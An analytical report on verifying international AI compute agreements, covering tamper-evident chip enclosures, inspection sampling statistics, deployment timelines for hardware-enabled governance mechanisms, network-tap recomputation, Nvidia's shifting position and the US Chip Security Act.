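Repairs are harder to accommodate, because an enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it. If even one in ten of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had required opening a server, a technician would have had to break a seal almost every day.

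Larger enclosures make this worse. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, a sealed eight-GPU server has a 17% chance of containing at least one failed GPU within five years, and a sealed 72-GPU rack has an 80% chance. These figures exclude failures of pumps, cables, power supplies and memory. Larger enclosures are easier to build, though, because they need less custom engineering around each chip and could fit standard rack dimensions.

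Spare chips inside the enclosure would let the system keep working after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne expect this to suit Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches. Google instead arranges its TPUs in a grid, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. Alternatively, authorised technicians could open the enclosure while an inspector or a camera watches, and then reseal it. That brings back labour costs and gives a dishonest technician regular opportunities to tamper with the hardware.

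Sensors also have to distinguish tampering from ordinary wear and maintenance. Nvidia has already had a mild version of this problem with some Hopper GPUs, which can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. According to Nvidia, this repair changes the measurements in the chip's attestation report, so older drivers treated healthy GPUs as suspect until the company updated its software.

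A false alarm would cost far more if it triggered a self-destruct mechanism. Suppose 100,000 accelerators cost $30,000 each and one enclosure in a thousand gives a false alarm each year. The owners would lose 100 accelerators a year, worth $3 million, without having done anything wrong. That is only 0.1% of the fleet's $3 billion value, but a fault that affected a whole production batch could destroy thousands of accelerators at once.

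### Catching large-scale tampering

Verification is possible even if an owner can defeat some enclosures, because a large training run needs many chips. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples took 29 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An owner with 1,000 altered chips of the same type would need about 290 days, and an owner with 10 would need 79 years. The verifier can therefore ignore a few altered chips if it can reliably detect 1,000 of them.

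Random inspection is well suited to this. If a fraction f of the devices have been altered, and inspectors examine k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If an owner has altered 1% of the chips in a fleet of 100,000, a verifier who inspects 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of inspections needed barely depends on the size of the fleet. Inspecting 300 chips out of a million would work about as well if 1% had been altered, although 1% would then be 10,000 chips instead of 1,000.

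This assumes that an inspection always reveals tampering. If it does so only with probability d, the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − f × d)<sup>k</sup>

With 300 inspections, the results are as follows:

| Share of devices altered | Inspection always works | Works half the time | Works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |
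| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

If an owner has altered 1% of its chips, the verifier would need about 600 inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming that inspecting an altered chip reveals the change half the time. If it reveals the change only one time in ten, the verifier would need about 3,000 inspections.

More inspections help only if the failures are independent, as when a tired inspector overlooks a scratch. An owner whose technique leaves no mark the inspectors know to look for would pass every inspection. It would therefore make sense to vary the methods and to send some of the sampled chips to a laboratory for dissection. Dissecting all 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the value of a 100,000-chip fleet.

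If normal work scratched 1% of the seals on an honest owner's machines, 300 inspections would have the same 95% chance of finding at least one scratched seal. The verifier would need either a second test to tell accidents from tampering or a rule that one damaged seal leads to a closer look rather than an accusation.

The sample must also come from a complete register, because a chip that is not in the register cannot be selected. The owner must not learn the selection early enough to swap devices.

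### What sampling cannot catch

Inspecting a random sample of chips is of little use when one altered chip is enough to defeat the safeguards. If an owner has extracted a key from one of 100,000 chips, inspecting 300 of them has a 0.3% chance of including that chip. After copying the key, the owner could also destroy the chip and report it as broken.

In some schemes, a single key could let an outsider's machine join an encrypted cluster and copy the model's weights. The worst theft would be of a key used to sign for everyone, such as the manufacturer's firmware key or the license authoriser's private key. Inspecting chips would not reveal such a theft, because the key isn't in the chips.

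Designers can make attacks on a single device less valuable by limiting what any one machine can receive and checking its reports against other evidence. If a server reports a small inference job but draws full power for a month, an inspection is warranted. This approach suits compute limits well because a false record from one chip can hide only about as much work as that chip can do.

### A company, a covert state and an overt state

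Petrie and Aarne judged in April 2025 that software backed by commercial TEEs might be secure enough when the owner is a company under domestic regulation, because the company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack it. TEE.fail, published six months later, weakens that argument because its attack needs only $1,000 of equipment and a handful of employees could carry it out. Ansari, writing in 2026, still expects commercial actors to rely mostly on software attacks and better-resourced groups to use physical ones, but any company that can afford a GPU server can afford the equipment for TEE.fail.

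The main deterrents are now the legal penalties and the chance that one of those employees talks. Repurposed confidential computing can still work here if the regulator adds seals and cameras to the servers and compares the logs with electricity use. This would be much cheaper than waiting for a guarantee processor.

A state acting covertly has a larger staff of specialists, so attestation from commercial TEEs should be given little weight unless other evidence supports it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using these attestations as a stopgap between states, backed by tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for signs of cheating.

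The purpose-built route has two advantages against a state that tampers covertly. The verifier can examine the guarantee processor's design and can choose or supply the seals. The enclosure then only has to make large-scale tampering visible to inspectors, which Ansari compares to how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear agreements. This goal is realistic, but it depends on inspectors who can enter the data centers and on seals that state laboratories have tried and failed to defeat, neither of which exists yet for AI chips.

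Seals and inspections only reveal tampering, so they don't stop a state that tampers openly. Commercial attestation is no obstacle either, because the state can stop using it. Firmware licensing is better, but one software flaw could unlock the whole fleet, and a voltage glitch while the chip checks the firmware's signature can defeat secure boot. Embedded off-switches and tamper-responsive enclosures force the state to defeat each chip or enclosure separately.

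The value of that protection depends on how much money and time each bypass takes. If defeating an enclosure cost $10,000 per chip, a state could unlock 10,000 chips for $100 million, a third of the price of new ones at $30,000 each. That would be a bargain for a country that cannot legally buy replacements. If each chip took a team one day, 20 teams would need 500 days, by which time newer chips might have overtaken the stolen ones. Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device is difficult to estimate, and nobody has published tests on an enclosed accelerator that would narrow the estimate.

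## How soon each route could cover the chips that matter

A mechanism that resists every attack achieves little if a cheater can use chips that don't have it. After the mechanism is developed, manufacturers or data-center operators have to put it into hardware, and then the unmodified chips have to become too few or too slow to matter. The last step can take the longest, and some published schedules leave it out.

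### Waiting for older chips to fall behind

For hardware built into accelerators, Petrie and Aarne allow 1–4 years for manufacturers to add it to all the leading designs. This is a rough guess because Nvidia keeps its design schedules private, though some sources say a major architecture change takes about three years from design to launch. They add 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones, based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI of how long an older generation of Nvidia chips stays useful for frontier development once a new one is on sale. The total is 3.7–7.9 years.

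The timeline starts when a manufacturer begins active work. If one began in October 2026, unmodified chips would no longer be used in frontier development by some point between mid-2030 and autumn 2034.

Displacement is this quick only because the stock of chips is growing so fast. Epoch AI put the growth of installed Nvidia computing power at about 2.3 times a year. If every new chip had the mechanism from a certain day, and nobody retired any old ones, the unmodified share after t years would be

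1 / 2.3<sup>t</sup>

which is about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. With growth of only 1.5 times a year, the unmodified share would take about 5.5 to 8 years to fall that far. Petrie and Aarne warn that the trend may not last beyond 2030, because AI would by then need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production.

Chips that have dropped out of frontier development still work. The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days in 2034, as it can now, and better algorithms would probably let it do more with the same compute. Displacement by newer chips is enough for an agreement meant to keep cheaters well behind the leading developers, but an agreement with a fixed limit on training runs would also have to account for the old chips by registering, guarding or destroying them.

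### Why the published estimates differ

The 2024 report on governable chips by Aarne, Fist and Withers gives a slightly longer schedule. As Ansari summarises it, leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and sufficiently wide deployment would take another 4 years, for a total of 5.5–8 years. The upper end almost matches Petrie and Aarne's, but Onni Aarne co-wrote both reports, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

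In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimate a much shorter time for a location device fitted next to existing chips, with one to two years for development and about a year for mass production and fitting.

| What is deployed | Before deployment starts | Until it is widespread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware built into new chips (2025 estimate) | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
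| Hardware built into new chips (2024 estimate) | 1.5–4 years | about 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Location device fitted to existing chips (2024 estimate) | 1–2 years | about 1 year | 2–3 years |

Most of the gap comes from the time new chips take to outnumber old ones. A retrofit avoids that wait by changing the old chips. The retrofit device is also easier to make because its processor can be far slower than an accelerator, so a factory can make many quickly. The work also doesn't have to wait for the next chip design.

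Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments are strongly committed and that somebody can find the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make new accelerators, and inspectors could check each chip there. Millions of existing chips are spread around the world with no central record, so a refitting programme would depend on owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers. An owner who hid 10% of its chips would still have them when the three years ended.

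None of these totals clearly includes the time needed to set up trustworthy production for a treaty. For the guarantee processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest locking factory equipment so that it can make only the approved design unless a representative of an international body authorises a change. Testers would check every processor, with chips from each production line going to randomly chosen testing sites. Governments would have to negotiate and staff all this, and they could do some of it during the engineering work only if they started before the design was finished.

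Ansari argues that governance through hardware depends on a few firms controlling advanced chip production, and that their control may last about as long as it takes to develop and deploy the hardware. Chinese manufacturers are trying to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. If they succeed, putting a mechanism in every new Nvidia chip would no longer be enough to cover all the new chips that matter.

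### The head start of commercial features

The repurposed route could already cover most of Nvidia's installed computing power. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data-center GPUs since 2023, beginning with the Hopper generation. If installed computing power has kept growing 2.3-fold a year since then, chips installed before 2023 now make up only about 4% of Nvidia's total. The share without confidential computing is somewhat higher, because customers kept buying older models for a while.

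Fewer chips have the features that large training runs need. Only Blackwell and later chips can encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs. Blackwell reached customers in volume around the start of 2025, so by the same calculation about 23% of today's computing power predates it, and Hopper chips sold since then add to the share without this encryption. By Epoch AI's displacement times, pre-Blackwell chips would become unimportant for frontier training between autumn 2027 and late 2028. Hardware that a manufacturer started designing now would reach the same coverage two to seven years later.

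These figures cover only Nvidia chips. Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Huawei make competing accelerators, and some major developers say they train mainly on them. A regulator would have to check what each type can attest to. Exempting chips that can't attest to anything would encourage developers to move sensitive work onto them.

Software can add features to chips that are already installed, though not always quickly. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode did not support the company's Grace CPUs, which manage the GPUs in its large Blackwell racks. Support for those racks arrived in October 2026. Firmware could also add signed location replies or, if the chips have enough protected memory, offline licensing. It cannot add encryption circuits to Hopper's NVLink connections or fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. Fixing that weakness will take new CPUs, which will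 need time to replace the installed ones, so the repurposed route can cover chips early only at its present level of security.

GPUs that support confidential mode may not be running it, and there seems to be no public count of those that are. The closest figure is for Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs and doesn't require confidential mode. Even if only two million AI chips existed, 100,000 would be 5% of them. A government could quickly increase the use of confidential mode by making it a condition of large contracts or export licenses, since operators can enable it when they restart a machine.

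For a training run across thousands of chips, some software is still missing or unproven, including an audited logging program and Nvidia's protection for multi-rack jobs. Somebody also has to build the checks that combine thousands of logs into one answer. Petrie and Aarne estimate about four person-years for basic checks, such as counting linked accelerators or the operations behind a result, and more than ten to explore sophisticated ones. A small team could finish the basic checks within a couple of years.

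At least one company, Lucid Computing, is working on the confidential computing route. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes a company of about 50 people whose software runs inside TEEs and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a chip is running a particular model or doing training. The article notes that the method depends on the inspected party's goodwill and cannot find hidden data centers, so installing it on more chips would not close the main gap in coverage.

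### FlexHEG and the 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies plan to build enormous data centers between 2025 and 2030. AI development after 2030 may still run on that equipment, even if the most consequential systems come years later. The growth formula shows how much depends on the starting date:

| All new chips have the mechanism from the start of | Unmodified share in early 2030 | Early 2032 | Early 2032 if growth is 1.5 times a year |
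|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 2% | 13% |
| 2028 | 19% | 4% | 20% |
| 2029 | 43% | 8% | 30% |
| 2030 | 100% | 19% | 44% |

At 2.3-fold growth a year, the stock of computing power doubles about every ten months. A ten-month delay therefore adds as much unmodified computing power as the world had in total when the delay began.

The full design will almost certainly miss 2027. Petrie and Aarne thought a large, well-funded project could begin deployment in two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate. By that estimate, even a fully funded project that had started in April 2025 would have begun deployment in April 2027 at the earliest. If integration proved difficult, deployment would have to wait for chip designers to include the hardware themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure alone would take one to three years.

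Funding of that size is hard to find in the funders' announcements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* describes a grant round to show that flexHEG is feasible and develop it further. Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute $2–10 million through its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, but that also had to cover other governance hardware, red-teaming and efforts to attract researchers. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap needs $10–100 million. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, $10 million would pay for 40 person-years of work, fewer than the 50 or more that the roadmap's separate components require.

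ARIA, the British agency that commissioned the flexHEG reports, has a related programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has concentrated since May 2026 on software tools that give quantitative guarantees about AI-produced code, models and control systems. Secure hardware is one of several possible demonstrations, alongside power grids and clinical trials. The tools might help verify a guarantee processor's firmware, but the programme does not commit ARIA to building the processor.

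An essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. The programme would aim to produce a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions, at level 5–6 of the nine-level readiness scale, which industry would then turn into a product. The flexHEG memo of August 2024 had aimed for at least level 7. The essay argues that companies will not develop the technology in time on their own, because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. Its author also worked on the flexHEG reports and, as an advocate, has more reason to underestimate the time needed than to overestimate it.

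If the programme began in October 2026 and manufacturers waited for its results before starting their own work, unmodified chips would stop mattering between mid-2033 and autumn 2037. This range adds the programme's three years to Petrie and Aarne's schedule, for a total of 6.7–10.9 years. Manufacturers could shorten this considerably by joining from the beginning.

Other evidence from 2026 also suggests the technology is not close to deployment. Free Times reported in June that the US government considered verification tools too immature to support an international treaty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues still recommend that the US speed up development of verification technology to prepare for automated AI research.

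### Refitting servers that are already running

A less ambitious device could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne advise developers who expect little help from industry to choose parts that disrupt the data center least and to accept weaker security and fewer functions.

One candidate is the *Datacenter Secure Control Module*, a standard plug-in board that handles server management and security. Operators can replace it without changing the motherboard, and Nvidia's 72-GPU racks use a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. The module can already access power readings and might also be able to read the GPUs' memory, so a governance version could at least measure power, like the existing flexHEG prototype. Because training traffic doesn't pass through the module, a fault in it should be less disruptive than a fault in a network card, but an owner could also more easily feed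 it false readings.

Replacing the network cards would give the verifier a much better view of large jobs. Nvidia's Blackwell racks have one card for each GPU, so a 10,000-GPU cluster would need 10,000 replacements. If a technician took half an hour per card, 20 technicians working 40-hour weeks could finish in just over six weeks. It would take longer to design a card that matched the existing one's speed and to persuade the operator to trust it with the whole cluster's traffic.

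Petrie and Aarne would first spend two to four person-years studying whether existing cards, such as Nvidia's ConnectX and Amazon's Nitro, could do the job with new firmware. If so, deployment would require the card makers to sign the firmware but would not require manufacturing new hardware. Developers could later reuse their work on a network card, including circuit designs and checking software, in other parts of an accelerator. Retrofitting might also be the only way to add a guarantee processor to the chips of a country that cannot buy new Nvidia hardware.

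Memory makers could eventually cover several accelerator designs at once by building governance functions into their memory. All leading accelerators use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are hard to manufacture, and companies such as Samsung are trying to put small processors inside them. A governance function there could take snapshots of a job and recheck some of its calculations. But it would apply only to accelerators built with the new memory, so coverage would still have to wait for these to replace older ones.

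### Recording the network instead of trusting the chip

Monitoring equipment can also sit outside the server, where it does not depend on anything the chip reports about itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes such a system for rival states. It uses *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, and would work like this:

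1. Taps inside the data center record the traffic to and from the AI servers and compute its fingerprints.
2. The verifier receives only the signed fingerprints. The data center's operator keeps the data.
3. The operator may add a list stating which fingerprints belong to which job.
4. The verifier later picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data.
5. The data goes into a sealed computing environment with no outside connection. Computers there check it against the fingerprints and run the selected work again.
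6. The environment releases only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether an approved model produced the recorded output.

The operator cannot change its account after step 2, because altered data would not match the fingerprints. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because several simple devices from different suppliers compute each fingerprint and compare their results. Guards, cameras and sensors for stray radio or sound signals are meant to stop either side from tampering with the equipment or using it to smuggle data out.

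Sampling keeps the repeated work small. Suppose a data center answers a million requests a day and 0.1% of them break the rules. Rerunning 1,000 randomly chosen requests each day would have a 63% chance of catching at least one violation on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. If the requests are of similar size, this adds about 0.1% to the computing work. The draft's goal is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

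The volume of data depends on where the taps go. A single 100 GB/s link between servers carries up to 8.6 petabytes a day, far too much to store for thousands of links, so the operator would need a way to reproduce that traffic exactly when challenged. Tokens entering and leaving a model take up much less space: a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, comes to about 350 gigabytes a day. The draft favours recording at this level, perhaps with fingerprints of the model's intermediate results to show that the operator ran the declared model.

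The approach suits inference better than training because most of a training run's traffic stays inside the cluster. Repeating a computation exactly is difficult in both cases. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. The checkers have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater will try to hide violations within that tolerance. The two sides must also agree on how to decide whether a mismatch came from a fault or from cheating.

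According to Free Times, the British company Amodo Design is developing recomputation to confirm that a data center is running an approved model and not training a new one. Like attested software, recomputation misses computers that inspectors don't know about. Taps also miss work that sends nothing through the monitored cables, so inspectors would also need to account for the chips' working time.

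The draft sets deployment within weeks or months as a design requirement, using parts that suppliers can already make in quantity. That schedule is untested, and the draft describes the system as still at the design stage. Using ordinary components avoids the years needed for new chips, but integration, security testing and negotiations over access would probably take longer than buying the equipment. A first monitored site seems more plausible a year or two after a serious project begins, and later sites could follow faster.

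### Whether an early start would delay better hardware

Using existing features now could speed up the move to dedicated hardware in some ways. Automated checks developed in TEE software could later move to guarantee processors. Programmers could begin work on these checks before the processor's log format is settled, using descriptions of computations from existing frameworks such as PyTorch. Chip registries, trained auditors and rules for handling suspicious results would also remain useful after the hardware changed.

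Much less would carry over to the parts that make flexHEG different. Companies protecting their model weights want better defences against tampering, and Petrie and Aarne expect the market to supply them. But these companies can accept a secret design from a supplier they trust, so they have little reason to pay for a processor that a rival government could inspect. If confidential computing satisfied commercial customers and domestic regulators, the remaining demand would come mainly from treaty negotiators, who buy few chips. Regulators might also write rules around Nvidia's report formats, which would make it harder to introduce another supplier's processor later.

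The sensible course is therefore to deploy what exists while funding the slower work. Registers, inspections and location checks need no new accelerators and could begin within about a year. Attested training logs, with seals on the servers, could follow as the multi-rack software matures. Network taps or replacement cards could go first to the few sites large enough for frontier training. Rules that specify the required evidence rather than a particular product would let stronger hardware replace weaker hardware as it becomes available.

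Work on the guarantee processor and its enclosure has to start before it is clear whether the other steps will fail. If governments relied on commercial TEEs until early 2029 and only then asked manufacturers to start on integrated hardware, the transition would end between autumn 2032 and late 2036 under Petrie and Aarne's schedule.

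## What chip makers, AI developers and US lawmakers will support

Nearly every governance mechanism requires chip manufacturers to cooperate. They sell confidential computing because customers want it. Customers have shown no comparable demand for governance features, and most of the pressure to build them has come from the US Congress.

### Who pays and who benefits

Confidential computing can win customers for a chip maker, because they get protection in return for a few percent of the chip's speed. The owner of a chip with governance hardware bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to a regulator or a treaty partner. An honest owner may gain some credibility, but few owners would pay much for that unless a rule made it valuable.

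According to CSIS, chip makers worry less about the engineering cost of location checks than about foreign buyers starting to see US chips as tools of US regulation. By a rough calculation, a company with $10 billion of annual foreign sales would lose $100 million a year if tracking reduced those sales by 1%. That is eight times the highest estimate for the landmark servers, $12.5 million a year.

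Hardware built into the chip would also be expensive to engineer. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI GPU costs more than $500 million on a 5-nanometer manufacturing process, with projections above $700 million for 3 nanometers and below. If a faulty governance circuit delayed such a chip, the maker could lose far more money than it spent on the circuit.

Liability also deters manufacturers. Honest customers will blame them if a governance feature wrongly disables or reports their chips, and the government will blame them if the feature misses a smuggler.

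AI developers have a strong interest in repurposed confidential computing because it can protect their weights, which are very valuable. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on it with cloud companies doesn't commit the developers or the cloud companies to giving a regulator the resulting records. Metering and licensing would cost developers money and might expose their training methods. A developer could still favour them if they also bound its competitors, since a limit that only honest companies observe puts those companies at a disadvantage. Developers have shown their preferences more through their products than through positions on chip legislation, so their support for governance hardware is largely a guess.

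### Nvidia's changing position

Transformer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In August of that year, after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about its H20 chip, Nvidia published a statement rejecting backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The statement made an exception for user-controlled software, which Nvidia did not consider a hardware backdoor. According to Transformer, Nvidia nevertheless saw fears about backdoors and fears about tracking as the same commercial problem, because either could make overseas customers lose trust in the company.

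Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool in December 2025 without saying whether the software would help against smuggling, according to Infobae. That year Nvidia also lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give US companies first access to AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the successful effort to keep the bill out of the annual defense bill, with White House backing. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, put the company's spending at $5 million. The act mainly concerned who could buy chips first, so the episode suggests that Nvidia will fight a threat to its sales even when the chips themselves would stay the same.

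As late as October 2026, Nvidia described the known diversion of US chips as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. But on 12 November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former chip designer, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said privately, in technical discussions, that they could implement the location checks in a bill he co-sponsors. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not confirm the account, and Foster wants the bill to pass.

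It is also unclear how new the admission was. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". But Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's judgement that the private remarks went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly.

This dispute became less important on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run Fleet Intelligence for Commerce Department audits. CBS News reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, and that it supports legislation to explicitly authorise new Commerce rules on remote access to chips. Such rules address the rental loophole that location checks leave open.

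Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what penalties a customer would face, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Its strongest sanction is probably to stop selling to the customer. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US investigation, on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

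At that hearing, held by the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a long supply chain, in which the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer".

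In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, a purpose Nvidia had declined to claim for it a year earlier. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he took no position on the Chip Security Act.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version on 15 May with Foster and other members of both parties, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original bill would have required location verification within 180 days. By July 2025, a draft submitted to the House Rules Committee also accepted on-site audits and company certifications.

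Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised version on 28 June as an addition to the House defense bill. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips sent abroad. The mechanism must give reliable evidence of whether the chips have gone to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce names. Huizenga's text accepts four kinds:

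- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic declarations that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism or combination that Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that the chips have not been diverted.

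The "attestations" in the text are declarations by a company, not reports signed by a chip. A US company that makes these declarations must keep continuous, secure control over the chips, including during repair and disposal. This option suits Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could account for chips in their own foreign data centers without tracking each one. Commerce may vary the requirements by region and company, so a little-known reseller might face pings or audits instead.

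The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

| Step | Deadline | If the Act became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Exports must have a mechanism | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
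| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after that study | End of 2030 |

The initial requirement covers only techniques that are feasible when the Act takes effect, which in practice means repurposed confidential computing and inspections. Purpose-built hardware could be added only through the later study. For that study, Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, their effect on performance and any new vulnerabilities they introduce, and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. Nobody has yet published that cost for an enclosed accelerator.

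The bill has become less demanding as it has moved through Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. That version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and imposed a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had not reached an unauthorized user. Huizenga's June text requires verification only to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations and makes the reporting duty optional. A register of exported chips and their users is also optional. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, argues that the register should be mandatory because treaty inspectors might need it later. Her argument is sound, since inspectors can sample only the chips on the register.

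Supporters sometimes overstate the bill's protections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and CSIS read an earlier draft similarly. Huizenga's June text states only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It does not ban manufacturers from adding any of these. The clause about physical changes also covers only location checks, so the later study could still lead to tamper-evident seals. A tamper-responsive enclosure that destroys the chip would be much harder to reconcile with the text.

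The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would not help verify domestic training runs. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other conditions, that they unduly burdened US competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million by 2031, mainly on ten extra employees. The Office did not calculate the cost to industry, including chip makers, because it does not consider new conditions on an export license a mandate under its legal definition.

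### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after US prosecutors announced the Super Micro smuggling indictment. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) confirms the date but gives no vote count. Huizenga's press release, *UNANIMOUS*, puts the vote at 42–0, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

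Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Banks' office, predicted that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. By November the Senate version contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported keeping them. The Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on the measures but had not endorsed them.

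On 4 December Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that House and Senate leaders had approved adding the three measures to the final package. Just before Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century. A Brookings Institution analyst interviewed in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) said that President Trump would find the package hard to veto because it contains military funding he wants. The Act is therefore likely to become law.

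### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "New" and "untested" are reasonable, because nobody has operated a landmark network for a whole export market and the published tests used a few cooperative machines. "Infeasible" is harder to defend now that Nvidia, the largest AI chip maker, is requiring customers to use its own location software. If Foster's account is right, the association's public position was also more pessimistic than what one of its most important members believed, so trade associations are a poor guide to what individual companies can do.

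In an earlier letter, trade associations asked for proof that the technology works at global scale before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that nobody can prove this without deploying the technology first. Huizenga's text allows requirements to vary, so Commerce could avoid this impasse by starting with high-risk buyers and expanding if the checks work.

Critics cited by CSIS object that some data centers have no internet connection, that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that an owner might deceive a location check with proxies or artificial delays. Audits and declarations cover disconnected sites, and a powered-down chip can respond later if the rules allow enough time. Deception is mainly a concern for methods that estimate a chip's exact position, not for those that put a hard limit on how far away it can be.

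The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the mechanisms the bill would require could weaken chips' security. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* answers that a delay-based check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. That is true of a simple ping, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power and temperature, which could reveal when a developer is training a model. Customers required to use it may therefore disclose more than a location check needs. A minimal, independently audited program would answer this objection better than assurances about the bill.

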